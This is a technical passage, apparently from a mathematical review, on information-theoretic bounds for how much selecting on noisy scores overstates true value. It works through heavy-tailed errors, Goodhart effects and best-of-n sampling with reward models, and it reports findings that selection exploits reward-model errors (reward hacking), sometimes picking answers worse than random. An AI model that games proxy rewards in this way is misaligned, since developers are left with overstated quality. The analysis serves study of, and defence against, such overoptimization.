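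Information that doesn't affect the loss can inflate this measure too. For example, a program choosing among several equally good hypotheses could encode its training data in that choice. Steinke and Zakynthinou therefore also propose a variant, evaluated CMI, that takes the loss function into account.

### Rare large errors behind a small average

A chooser has a million equally good options whose scores have independent normal errors. She takes the top-scoring option one time in a hundred and otherwise picks at random. Her information usage is only 0.08 nats, so the average overstatement is at most $0.41\sigma$, and its actual value is about $0.05\sigma$. But when she takes the top-scoring option, its score is too high by $4.9\sigma$ on average. If $\sigma$ is 3 points, the bound is 1.2 points, while the one report in a hundred that uses the top score is too high by an average of nearly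 15 points.

Steinke and Zakynthinou give the equivalent example for learning. An algorithm returns a fixed hypothesis with probability $1-p$ and a completely overfitted one with probability $p$. Its conditional mutual information (CMI) is about $pn$, so a bound based on CMI cannot guarantee a failure probability much below $\mathrm{CMI}/n$. A rare failure adds little to mutual information because mutual information is an average.

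High confidence therefore requires many more test items under Xu and Raginsky's theorem. If the tester in the earlier example wants 99.9% confidence instead of 95%, the number required rises from about 39,800 to about 1.8 million. The older method of counting options, which checks all ten at once, still requires only about 2,000, so it is much better when the list of options is short and the tolerance for failure is low.

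### Errors with heavy tails

Suppose a glitch in the evaluation adds 100 points to an option's score with probability 0.001, and the score is otherwise exact. The error has a standard deviation of 3.16. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good options uses at most $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats, of mutual information. If we put the standard deviation into the bound in place of $\sigma$, we get $3.16\sqrt{2 \times 6.9}$, or about 12 points. But the glitch hits at least one option 63% of the time, and an affected option then wins, so the winner's error averages about 63 points.

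The theorem still holds, because its $\sigma$ is the sub-Gaussian parameter, not the standard deviation. For this error the smallest valid parameter is 26.9, which gives a bound of 99.9 points. That bound is correct but nearly useless, since no error can exceed 100. In practice, it is also hard to know that $\sigma$ should be so large. Someone who checked 500 scores against the truth would have a 61% chance of seeing no glitch, and would then conclude that the scores were exact.

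Some errors have no valid $\sigma$ at all, and these need a different bound. Russo and Zou's appendix deals with errors whose tails fall off exponentially, which is slower than a normal distribution's. An error is sub-exponential with parameters $(\sigma, b)$ if the sub-Gaussian condition holds for $|\lambda| < 1/b$, though perhaps not beyond. Setting $\lambda = 1/b$ in the usual proof gives

$$\mathbf{E}[\phi_T-\mu_T] \;\le\; b\,I(T;\phi) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2b},$$

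which grows in proportion to the information instead of its square root. Jiao and colleagues sharpen this. As long as $I(T;\phi)$ is at most $\sigma^2/2b^2$, the best $\lambda$ is still in the permitted range, and the original bound holds. More generally, they show that

$$\mathbf{E}[\phi_T-\mu_T] \;\le\; \inf_{\lambda>0} \frac{I(T;\phi)+\psi(\lambda)}{\lambda},$$

where $\psi(\lambda)$ is any suitable upper limit on $\log \mathbf{E}[e^{\lambda(\phi_i-\mu_i)}]$. For exponentially distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 1,000 equal options is overstated by 6.5. This bound gives 9.2, whereas $\sqrt{2\log 1000}$ is only 3.7.

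If that expectation is infinite for every positive $\lambda$, Jiao and colleagues replace mutual information as well. Let $r$ be the number of times likelier a given combination of choice and scores is than it would be if the two were independent. Their measure $I_\alpha(T;\phi)$ is the average of $|r-1|^\alpha$ under independence. If $(\mathbf{E}|\phi_i-\mu_i|^\beta)^{1/\beta} \le \sigma$ for every option, and $1/\alpha + 1/\beta = 1$, then

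$$\bigl|\mathbf{E}[\phi_T-\mu_T]\bigr| \;\le\; \sigma\, I_\alpha(T;\phi)^{1/\alpha}.$$

For $\beta = 2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, the right-hand side is at most $\sigma\sqrt{m-1}$. In the glitch example that is again 99.9 points. Viakhirev and colleagues' worst case for independent errors of known variance is 71 points, much closer to the actual overstatement. For larger $\beta$ the limit grows like $m^{1/\beta}$, and Jiao and colleagues construct errors for which the overstatement grows almost that fast. With $\beta = 4$, going from a thousand options to a million could multiply the overstatement by more than five, whereas with normal errors it rises by half.

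Zhang and colleagues show why changing the formula but keeping mutual information would not be enough. In their example, a chooser takes the top score with a probability proportional to $1/\log m$ and otherwise picks at random. The table applies this to errors that exceed $x$ with probability $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, with the chooser's probability set to exactly $1/\log m$. These errors have a standard deviation of 4.47, which the third column uses in the original bound.

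| Number of options | Mutual information (nats) | Original formula | Actual overstatement | Rényi information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 4.9 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.74 | 5.4 | 15 | 8.6 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.84 | 5.8 | 29 | 21 |

The mutual information never reaches 1 nat, but the overstatement grows without limit. Mutual information averages the logarithm of the ratio $r$. Zhang and colleagues instead use Rényi mutual information, which averages a power of $r$ and so gives much more weight to the rare cases in which the scores make one choice vastly more likely. The last column shows the version of order 2, which is the logarithm of the average of $r$. For errors with tails like $e^{-x^\theta}$, their bound grows like the Rényi information to the power $1/\theta$, which here is its square. The bound also contains sizeable constants that remain even when the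 choice is independent of the scores.

### When selection stops raising true value

Heavy tails can affect the true value of the chosen option as well as inflate its score. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), an online essay by Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas, examines this effect. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In the essay's model, each option has a random true value $V$ and an independent error $X$, which can be noise or systematic error. The chooser keeps only options whose proxy score $V+X$ exceeds a threshold $t$.

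As $t$ rises, the outcome depends on the tails:

- If $X$ has tails lighter than an exponential, and $V$ has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options grows without limit.
- If $X$ is heavy-tailed, and its tail is heavier than $V$'s by more than a linear factor, the average true value returns to what a random pick would give.

To see why, suppose the total $V + X$ has to reach 10. If $V$ and $X$ are both standard normal, the negative log-probability of a value $x$ is about $x^2/2$ nats. That gives 25 nats for 5 + 5 and 50 for 10 + 0, so the most likely high scorers have a good deal of both. If the negative log-probability grows like $\sqrt{x}$ instead, 5 + 5 gives 4.5 nats and 10 + 0 only 3.2. Extreme totals then come almost entirely from one source, and if the error has the heavier tail, that source is the error.

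"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result, since the chooser still does as well as she would by picking at random. When the error is independent of the true value, selecting on the score never does worse than that.

The essay's main application is an AI system that writes many research plans, and people keep the highest-rated ones. Kwa and Thomas conclude that the raters' errors should be light-tailed, but they doubt their independence assumption because more ambitious plans probably vary more in their true value and are harder to rate.

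The sequel, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), studies training with a KL penalty. It proves that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference distribution, there are distributions with both an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. The construction makes extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose scores exceed $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, for $x$ above 1. Raising the probability of a score above one million from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$ adds 15 to the average score, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, adding 15 to the average requires at least 112 nats. If the true value is light-tailed, such a small divergence can barely change its average, so nearly all of the gain in score is error. The theorem shows that such distributions exist,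 but not that training would find them.

Light-tailed error does not guarantee safety unless the error is independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value $V$ is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error is unbiased and light-tailed at every true value, but only mediocre options can get extreme scores by luck. The paper gives the limiting true value as 0, but it is 1, because selection favours options at the top of the mediocre range. With either limit, the true value stops growing as selection gets stronger.

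Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that picking the highest-scoring option can be worse than picking at random. If the errors are normal but largest for the worst options, those options eventually get the highest scores as the number of options grows. In one of their simulations the selected option was worse than the average random pick, and in another failing case the score still ranked pairs of options correctly 83% of the time. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when such a decline begins. If correct answers score one point higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers have a standard deviation 0.3 points larger, the highest-scoring wrong answer draws level with the highest-scoring correct one at about 260 samples.

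### What measurements of reward models show

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Scores were approximately normal for Starling on 16,000 texts written by a chat model and for Pythia on random strings of tokens. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. The highest-scoring string they found in a separate search scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. Using it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of divergence from the chat model and raise the average score by only about 0.02, far from the gains at small divergence that the theorem describes.

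Zhang and colleagues likewise report that rewards from open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and they had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially for some experiments.

Estimates from samples of this size are quite uncertain, however. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the standard error of a fitted tail shape as roughly $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of extreme observations and $\xi$ is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a heavy one. The top 1% of 16,000 scores is 160 observations, so an estimate of zero has a margin of error of about ±0.15. That range includes heavy tails that fall off only as the inverse seventh power of the score. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) has even less data for each estimate, because it estimates the tail separately for each prompt from that prompt's candidate answers alone.

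The tail of the scores may also be the wrong thing to measure. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all on the same set of programming problems, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than answers overall. One of the six involved a Starling 7B reward model, the kind whose scores had looked safely normal. Choosing the program it scored highest out of 32 gave a correct one 16.5 percentage points less often than choosing at random.

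Gui and colleagues then tried to predict where limiting the number of samples would help. The correctness of top-scoring answers in one half of the data predicted this for the other half with an AUC of 0.98 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). The reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well, at 0.97, but the spread of the top scores had an AUC of only 0.36.

Even a direct check of correctness is valid only up to the number of samples tested. In Gui and colleagues' simulations with one mildly heavy-tailed error distribution, true value kept rising up to 512 samples, although their theorem implies it must eventually fall back to the average.

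## Counting and reducing the information an optimizer uses

Even when the noise is light-tailed, applying the bound requires a number for the information usage. The exact number depends on the unknown true values, but any larger number also gives a valid, though looser, bound. Four rules give such numbers from things a chooser can find out: how many options there were, what she saw of the results, how often she looked, and how far her choices stray from a default fixed beforehand.

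### Four upper limits

A choice among $m$ options uses at most $\log m$ nats, because the information used can't exceed the entropy $H(T)$, which is largest when all the options are equally likely. Someone who can't remember whether she considered a thousand options or a million can assume a million, which raises the bound by only 41%.

Options that give identical results on the data count as one, so an infinite set of options can reduce to a finite one. Russo and Zou apply this to classifiers trained on $n$ examples with noisy labels. If the family of classifiers has VC dimension $d$ (the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way), it can label the $n$ examples in at most $(en/d)^d$ different ways. Selection therefore uses at most $d\log(en/d)$ nats of information. For $d = 10$ and 1,000 examples, this is 56 nats, and the training error understates the true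 error by at most 17 percentage points on average. Xu and Raginsky suggest rounding real-valued parameters. If ten parameters are rounded to 2,000 possible values each, selection uses at most 76 nats.

Often the chooser sees only a summary $K$ of the results, such as a chart or a pass mark. Her choice then can't carry more information about the noise than $K$ does. To prove this, split the information that $K$ and $T$ jointly carry in two ways:

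$$I(K;\phi) + I(T;\phi\mid K) \;=\; I(T;\phi) + I(K;\phi\mid T).$$

Anyone who knows $K$ learns nothing more about the noise from $T$, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right is never negative, and therefore $I(T;\phi) \le I(K;\phi) \le H(K)$. The first of these inequalities is the data-processing inequality again. A developer who has a million candidate models but receives only one yes-or-no answer uses at most one bit. In Russo and Zou's example, an analyst plots her data and uses only the number of clusters, $K$. If the clusters are real, almost every fresh dataset would show the same number, so $H(K)$ is close to zero and the plot does little harm. The bound $H(K)$ no longer applies if she also looks at the individual scores, because her choice can then depend on more than $K$.

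Information from successive looks adds up. If $Y_j$ is the answer to the $j$-th query, then

$$I(Y_1,\dots,Y_k;\phi) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} I(Y_j;\phi\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{j-1}),$$

which follows from applying the definition of mutual information one answer at a time. The analyst may choose each query in the light of earlier answers. That choice adds nothing to the sum, because it depends only on answers already counted. Russo and Zou turn this chain rule into a running budget. The analyst fixes a total in advance, subtracts the cost of each answer, and stops when the budget runs out.

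When $\sigma$ is 3 points, keeping the overstatement within 1 point allows the optimizer 1/18 of a nat of information, about a twelfth of a bit, so one yes-or-no answer could exceed the limit. With a test of 10,000 items scored right or wrong, $\sigma$ is at most half a point and the limit is 2 nats, almost enough for three such answers.

The fourth rule compares the choice with a reference distribution $Q$ over the options, which the chooser must fix without looking at the noise. For every choice and set of scores,

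$$\log\frac{P(T\mid\phi)}{Q(T)} = \log\frac{P(T\mid\phi)}{P(T)} + \log\frac{P(T)}{Q(T)}.$$

Averaging both sides gives

$$\mathbf{E}_\phi\bigl[D(P_{T\mid\phi}\,\|\,Q)\bigr] = I(T;\phi) + D(P_T\,\|\,Q).$$

The last term is never negative, so for any $Q$ the average KL divergence from $Q$ is an upper limit on the information usage. The limit is close to the true usage when $Q$ is a good guess at how often each option is chosen. Suppose the chooser takes the option with the top score, and $Q$ gives an established option 90% and splits the remaining 10% equally among nine newcomers. If the established option wins 90% of the time, the average divergence is 0.54 nats, while counting the ten options gives a limit of 2.30. If it wins only half the time and the newcomers are equally likely to win otherwise, the true usage is 1.79 nats, but the average divergence is 2.30, no better than counting.

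This rule matters most for language models, because developers already track the KL divergence between a trained model and its reference distribution. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is below $\log n$. The limit holds on average over repetitions with fresh human comparisons and a new reward model each time, while a developer usually sees only one training run. It also requires the reference model to be independent of the reward model's noise, which it isn't if an earlier round of training used the same comparisons.

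Resampling the data gives an estimate of the information usage instead of a limit. Russo and Zou tried this on least-angle regression, a method that adds predictors to a model one at a time, using 100 observations and 1,000 candidate predictors, of which 20 had real effects. As those effects grew stronger, the estimated usage and the actual bias both fell. But such estimates can be far too low, because the entropy of the winners in 100 reruns can't exceed $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, even if a thousand options are equally likely to win.

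### Adding noise to the answers

A chooser who sees each score only after someone has added random noise to it learns less about the original error. Let the score have normal error with variance $\sigma^2$, and let the added noise be normal with variance $w^2$. A normal quantity with variance $v$ has entropy $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e v)$. Before anyone knows the score, the answer has variance $\sigma^2 + w^2$. Once the score is known, only $w^2$ remains, so the answer leaks

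$$\tfrac12\log(\sigma^2+w^2) - \tfrac12\log w^2 \;=\; \tfrac12\log\Bigl(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{w^2}\Bigr)$$

nats. Engineers call $\sigma^2/w^2$ the signal-to-noise ratio, though here the "signal" is the evaluation's own error, which the chooser should not be exploiting. With equal variances each look leaks 0.35 nats, and with ten times the variance it leaks 0.05. For errors that aren't normal, Russo and Zou prove a limit of $\sigma^2/w^2$, at least twice as large.

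In the example of ten equal options with 3 points of noise, suppose the chooser sees all ten scores after more noise, with ten times the variance of the original, is added to each. She then learns at most 0.48 nats, and the bound on the overstatement falls from 6.4 points to 2.9. The actual overstatement falls from 4.6 points to 1.4. The added noise doesn't make her choice worse here, because the options are equally good. With two options whose true values are 3 points apart, it lowers her chance of picking the better one from 76% to 58%.

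The case for adding noise to the answers is stronger when an analyst asks many questions and lets each depend on earlier answers. Russo and Zou give an example, following Dwork and colleagues. Suppose $n$ people each provide $k$ measurements, all of them pure noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a true average of zero. The analyst first asks for the average of each measurement. She then asks for the average of a weighted sum of all $k$, where each weight is proportional to the average she was just given and the squared weights add to one. Each weight has the same sign as the chance error in its measurement's average, so every error raises the final answer. That answer is about $\sigma\sqrt{k/n}$, although the true value is zero. With 10,000 people and 10,000 measurements, it is about $\sigma$, which is a hundred times the standard deviation of the average she would get with weights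 chosen in advance.

Now add normal noise with variance $\sigma^2\sqrt{j}/n$ to the $j$-th answer. The original average has error variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the answer leaks at most $1/(2\sqrt j)$ nats, and by the chain rule $k$ answers leak at most

$$\sum_{j=1}^k \frac{1}{2\sqrt j} \;\le\; \sqrt{k}\ \text{nats}.$$

Putting $\sqrt{k}$ into the bound, with $\sigma/\sqrt n$ in place of $\sigma$, gives a selection error of order $\sigma k^{1/4}/\sqrt n$. The noise added to the next answer is of the same order. Russo and Zou conclude that for jointly normal scores, the average error of the answer to query $k+1$ is at most a constant times $\sigma k^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, whatever strategy the analyst follows. Their constant is large, but Xu and Raginsky's bound on the size of the error implies that after 10,000 queries on 10,000 people the average error is at most $0.22\sigma$, compared with about $\sigma$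 when the answers are exact.

Exact answers can become worthless once $k$ reaches the order of $n$, while noised answers remain accurate as long as $k$ is small compared with $n^2$. Dwork and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of noise. Some particle physicists already work roughly this way, choosing their analysis on deliberately obscured data and using the real data only to compute the final result. But an analyst who fixes her questions in advance, or asks only a few, is better off with exact answers. Russo and Zou also remark that most analysts are looking for real effects and are far less adversarial than the worst case.

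### Choosing by softmax

Randomness can go into the choice itself. In softmax selection, the chooser picks option $i$ with probability

$$P(T=i\mid\phi) = \frac{e^{\phi_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is called the temperature. An option that scores $\tau$ points higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to win. A temperature near zero amounts to taking the top score, and a very high one to picking at random.

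Russo and Zou derive this formula by finding the rule with the largest $H(T\mid\phi)$ for a given expected score. Xu and Raginsky consider a chooser who maximizes her score minus a penalty on information usage. Because she can't compute that usage, they replace it with the average KL divergence from a fixed $Q$, as the fourth rule allows. She then does best by picking option $i$ with probability proportional to $Q(i)\,e^{\phi_i/\tau}$. The usual objective for training a language model against a reward model has the same form, so its KL penalty can be read as a penalty on an upper bound on information usage.

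Softmax selection is equivalent to adding noise to every score and taking the largest. The noise has to follow the Gumbel distribution with scale $\tau$, for which the probability of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x/\tau})$. *Differentially Private Top-k Selection via Canonical Lipschitz Mechanism* (2022) derives this from a race between clocks. A Gumbel variable can be written as $-\tau\log E_i$, where $E_i$ is an exponentially distributed waiting time with mean 1. Then

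$$\arg\max_i\,(\phi_i - \tau\log E_i) \;=\; \arg\min_i\, \frac{E_i}{e^{\phi_i/\tau}}.$$

The quantity on the right is the waiting time of a clock that rings at rate $e^{\phi_i/\tau}$. The chance that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax probability.

For softmax selection the overstatement has an exact formula. Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, prove it for learning algorithms. In the notation for scores,

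$$\mathbf{E}[\phi_T-\mu_T] = \tau\,\bigl(I(T;\phi) + L(T;\phi)\bigr),$$

where $L$ is the same KL divergence as mutual information but with the two distributions swapped. The proof compares the average of $\log P(T\mid\phi)$ in the real situation with its average when $T$ and $\phi$ are independent. By definition the difference is $I + L$. But $\log P(T\mid\phi)$ is $\phi_T/\tau$ minus a term that depends on $\phi$ alone. That term has the same average in both situations and cancels, which leaves the overstatement divided by $\tau$.

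Combining this with Proposition 3.1 gives a bound that doesn't mention information at all. Write $g$ for the overstatement. The exact formula implies $I \le g/\tau$, so $g \le \sigma\sqrt{2g/\tau}$, and therefore

$$g \;\le\; \frac{2\sigma^2}{\tau}.$$

This bound does not depend on the number of options. For 3 points of noise and a temperature of 6, the overstatement is at most 3 points, whether there are ten options or a million. With the ten equal options, it is about 1.3 points. Choosing the option with the top score instead gives an overstatement of 4.6 points with ten options and 14.6 with a million.

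But softmax chooses less accurately. With two options 3 points apart, softmax at this temperature picks the better one 61% of the time instead of 76%. Russo and Zou simulated selecting 100 options from a larger pool, with 1,000 good options among 100,000 worthless ones. When the good options were far ahead, softmax and top-score selection both found them almost every time, and softmax had much less bias. When the good options were barely ahead, both rules did badly. When the gap was moderate, softmax had less bias but picked more worthless options.

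### The exponential mechanism and private best-of-n

In privacy research, softmax selection is called the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007 to achieve differential privacy. A procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing one person's record in a dataset multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$. If changing one record moves each score by at most $\Delta$, the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula each change by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta/\tau}$. The probability of any outcome therefore changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\Delta/\tau}$, which equals $e^\varepsilon$ when $\tau = 2\Delta/\varepsilon$.

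McSherry and Talwar also showed that, with probability at least $1-\beta$, the chosen score is within $\tau\log(m/\beta)$ of the highest, as *Faster Differentially Private Top-k Selection* (2024) recounts. For 1,000 options and 95% confidence, the gap is at most about 9.9 times the temperature $\tau$.

*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) applies this to reward models trained on people's private judgments. Its private version of best-of-n draws $n$ answers from a language model, adds Gumbel noise to each reward-model score, and returns the answer with the highest noised score. The noise has scale $\tau = 2\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the most that one person's data could change any score. Each response is then $\varepsilon$-differentially private with respect to the reward model's training data. The guarantee depends on $\Delta$, which is hard to establish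 for a neural network.

Their main theorem concerns the true value of the answers. Let $e$ be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on answers from the reference distribution. The theorem compares private best-of-n with any target distribution of answers. It uses a coverage coefficient $C$, the average, over the target's answers, of how many times likelier the target makes an answer than the reference distribution does. If the target keeps the better half of the answers, for instance, $C$ is 2. For large enough $n$, the expected loss of true value relative to the target is at most of order

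$$\tau C + \frac{e^2}{\tau} + e\sqrt{C}.$$

The first term reflects the good information in the reward model that too much noise wastes, and the second reflects the errors that selection can exploit when there is too little noise. The two balance at $\tau^* = e/\sqrt C$, where the total is $3e\sqrt C$. Huang and colleagues had earlier shown that any algorithm of this kind loses at least $\tfrac14 e\sqrt C$ in some cases, so the result is the best possible up to a constant factor.

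Privacy calls for a noise scale of at least $2\Delta/\varepsilon$. This is no more than $\tau^*$ when

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \varepsilon^* = \frac{2\Delta\sqrt C}{e}.$$

Jain and colleagues describe privacy above this threshold as free, but this holds only if the noise stays at $\tau^*$. In their example, $e$ is 0.35, $\Delta$ is 0.1 and $C$ is 2, so the threshold is about 0.8. If a developer chooses $\varepsilon = 8$ and cuts the noise to the minimum that privacy requires, the three-term total rises from 1.5 to 5.4, nearly all of it from exploited errors.

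The theorem assumes that the reward model's errors are normally distributed across the answers to a prompt. The calculation also needs them to be independent of true value, an assumption that Kwa and Thomas doubted in their own model. Without normality, Jain and colleagues no longer have a simple formula for the threshold, and the term for exploited errors can become much larger. Jain and colleagues also estimate that the large-$n$ result applies only beyond about 10,000 samples when true rewards are between 0 and 5 and the noise scale is 1.

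Under the same assumptions, the average error in the winning answer's score approaches $e^2/\tau$ as $n$ grows, whereas with plain best-of-n it can keep growing in proportion to $e\sqrt{\log n}$.

$C$ is unknown in practice, so nobody can check whether a given $\varepsilon$ is above the threshold. Jain and colleagues therefore propose a second method, PrivITP. It uses one batch of answers to set a cutoff, then adds noise to the cutoff and to the scores of a second batch. It rejects every answer in the second batch that scores below the cutoff and accepts each of the others with a probability that rises with how far its score is above the cutoff. PrivITP adapts a method by Huang and colleagues that uses a cutoff without added noise.

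Jain and colleagues tested all four methods on answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, using four reward models and three sets of mathematics and science questions. At 4,096 samples, plain best-of-n changed accuracy by between −12.7% and +10.8% relative to the unselected answers, and reduced it in four of the twelve settings. Private best-of-n improved accuracy in all twelve, though some of the gains were smaller than their standard errors. It beat plain best-of-n in five settings, including the four where plain best-of-n reduced accuracy, and lost to it in the other seven. Compared with plain best-of-n, the noise lowered accuracy by up to five percentage points where the reward model was reliable and prevented much larger losses where it wasn't.

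PrivITP did better than private best-of-n in all twelve settings, though often by less than the standard error. The version without added noise did better than PrivITP in eleven. So in these tests, a cautious cutoff protected accuracy at least as well as added noise did. The experiments also don't separate noise in the reward scores from systematic error, because each reward model was trained only once.

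### One record and all the records

Differential privacy limits what an output reveals about any one record, which is a weaker guarantee than low information usage. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (2016) states the guarantee in terms of mutual information and describes its purpose as assuring one participant that his answers are concealed. The noise in a reward model, however, comes from all $N$ records together. Bun and Steinke (2016) prove in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* that an $\varepsilon$-differentially private output carries at most $\varepsilon^2N/2$ nats about $N$ independent records. If the records depend on one another, the bound is $\varepsilon^2N^2/2$.

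The total can grow with $N$. Suppose someone publishes 100,000 independent yes-or-no answers, each equally likely to be yes or no, after flipping each one with probability 31%. This is differentially private with $\varepsilon = 0.8$. Each published answer reveals only 0.07 nats about the original, but together they reveal about 7,400 nats.

PrivITP uses a common relaxation of differential privacy that allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability $\delta$. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) shows that this version does not usefully limit the total information in general, even when $\delta$ is exponentially small. For $N$ independent fair bits, *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) gives a limit of $(e^\varepsilon - 1 + \delta)N$ nats and then improves on it, but the limit is also proportional to $N$.

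For a single response, counting the samples gives a much tighter limit. At $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and 100,000 independent comparisons, Bun and Steinke's privacy limit is 32,000 nats, while a choice among 4,096 answers can use at most about 8.3 nats. The privacy limit is the smaller of the two only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.013. With $\Delta = 0.1$, an $\varepsilon$ that low would require Gumbel noise with a scale of more than 15, compared with a typical reward-model error of 0.35, and the choice would be close to random.

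## Best-of-n sampling worked through with numbers

Best-of-$n$ sampling is the simplest way to select outputs with a reward model. A developer draws $n$ answers to a prompt from a language model, scores each with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change, and $n$ is the only setting. The procedure is simple enough that we can calculate the overstatement exactly in some cases and see how close the information bound is.

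### The KL divergence

An answer's percentile $u$ is the fraction of answers from the reference distribution that score lower. If no two answers tie, the percentile of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ draws lies below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so the winner's percentile has density $nu^{n-1}$. Best-of-n sampling therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$. With $n=4$, the answers with the very highest scores become four times as likely, and the median answer becomes half as likely.

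The KL divergence from the reference distribution is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winners:

$$D = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbf{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step holds because the winner's $-\log u$ exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-nt}$, so it is exponential with mean $1/n$. The divergence is 0.64 nats for $n=4$ and 5.93 nats for $n=1{,}024$, the latter about one nat less than $\log n$.

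This formula does not depend on the reward model, so a reward model that assigns scores at random produces the same divergence as a perfect one. The divergence measures how strongly the developer selects, but not what the selection favours.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its simplest example is a model that gives a good answer or a bad one with equal probability. Best-of-n returns the bad answer with probability $2^{-n}$, so the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at $n=16$ and keeps growing with $n$.

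The discrepancy comes from drawing the same answer more than once. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ nats. For 16 long answers, none likelier than one in a million, the error is at most 0.0005 nats. The formula fails for short answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. If the model gives its top-scoring answer one time in 20, the divergence levels off at $\log 20$, or 3.0 nats, however many samples the developer draws. Using the formula anyway still gives a valid bound on the overstatement, but a looser one.

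Beirami and colleagues also consider how often the winner outscores a fresh draw from the reference distribution. If there are no ties, the fresh draw is the highest of $n+1$ answers with probability $1/(n+1)$, so the winner outscores it with probability $n/(n+1)$, which is 94% for $n=16$ and 99.9% for $n=1{,}024$. These percentages are for the proxy score and would be the same if the scores were random.

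### Selecting on pure noise

Suppose that all answers to a prompt are equally good and that the reward model gives each an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The overstatement is then the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. Since the average KL divergence from the reference distribution is an upper limit on the information usage, Russo and Zou's bound gives

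$$\text{overstatement} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\Bigl(\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}\Bigr)}.$$

The table compares this with the actual overstatement and with the cruder bound that uses $\log n$.

| $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Actual overstatement | Bound from KL divergence | Bound from $\log n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 2.35 |
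| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 2.88 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 3.25 | 3.44 | 3.72 |

The bound from the KL divergence is about 10% above the actual value at $n=2$ and 6% above it at $n=1{,}024$. The bound from $\log n$ is more than twice the actual value at $n=2$.

The $\log n$ bound treats the $n$ drawn answers as the options and counts everything the winner's position reveals about their scores, including the losers' scores. The KL bound treats every answer the model could give as an option and, in this example, counts only how selection changes the distribution of the winner's score. For $n=10$, the KL formula gives 1.40 nats, the same figure that remained in the proof of the bound after the nine losing scores were dropped.

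Like Proposition 3.1, the KL bound still holds when the answers differ in quality or the reward model's errors on similar answers are correlated.

### When the answers differ in quality

Now suppose the answers differ, with true values $V$ normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, and the reward model adds an independent normal error with mean zero and variance $e^2$. The score $S$ then has variance $s^2+e^2$. Let $m_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, given in the table's column of actual overstatements. The winner's score exceeds $\mu$ by $m_n\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$ on average.

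To see how much of this excess is real, split the true value into a part that follows the score and a remainder:

$$V-\mu = k\,(S-\mu) + R, \qquad k = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}.$$

This value of $k$ makes $R$ uncorrelated with $S$. For jointly normal variables that means $R$ is independent of $S$, so selecting on the score leaves its average at zero. On average, then, a fraction $k$ of the winner's excess score is real and the rest is error:

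$$\text{true gain} = \frac{m_n s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}, \qquad \text{overstatement} = \frac{m_n e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

With $s = 4$ points and $e = 3$ points, the winner of 16 samples scores on average 8.83 points above the mean, of which 5.65 are true gain and 3.18 are error. With 1,024 samples, the winner averages 16.24 points above the mean, and both the true gain (10.39) and the error (5.85) nearly double. If the error is treated as noise, the KL bound limits the winner's average error to 5.75 points at $n=16$. The bound is looser here than for pure noise because much of the selection acts on real differences in quality.

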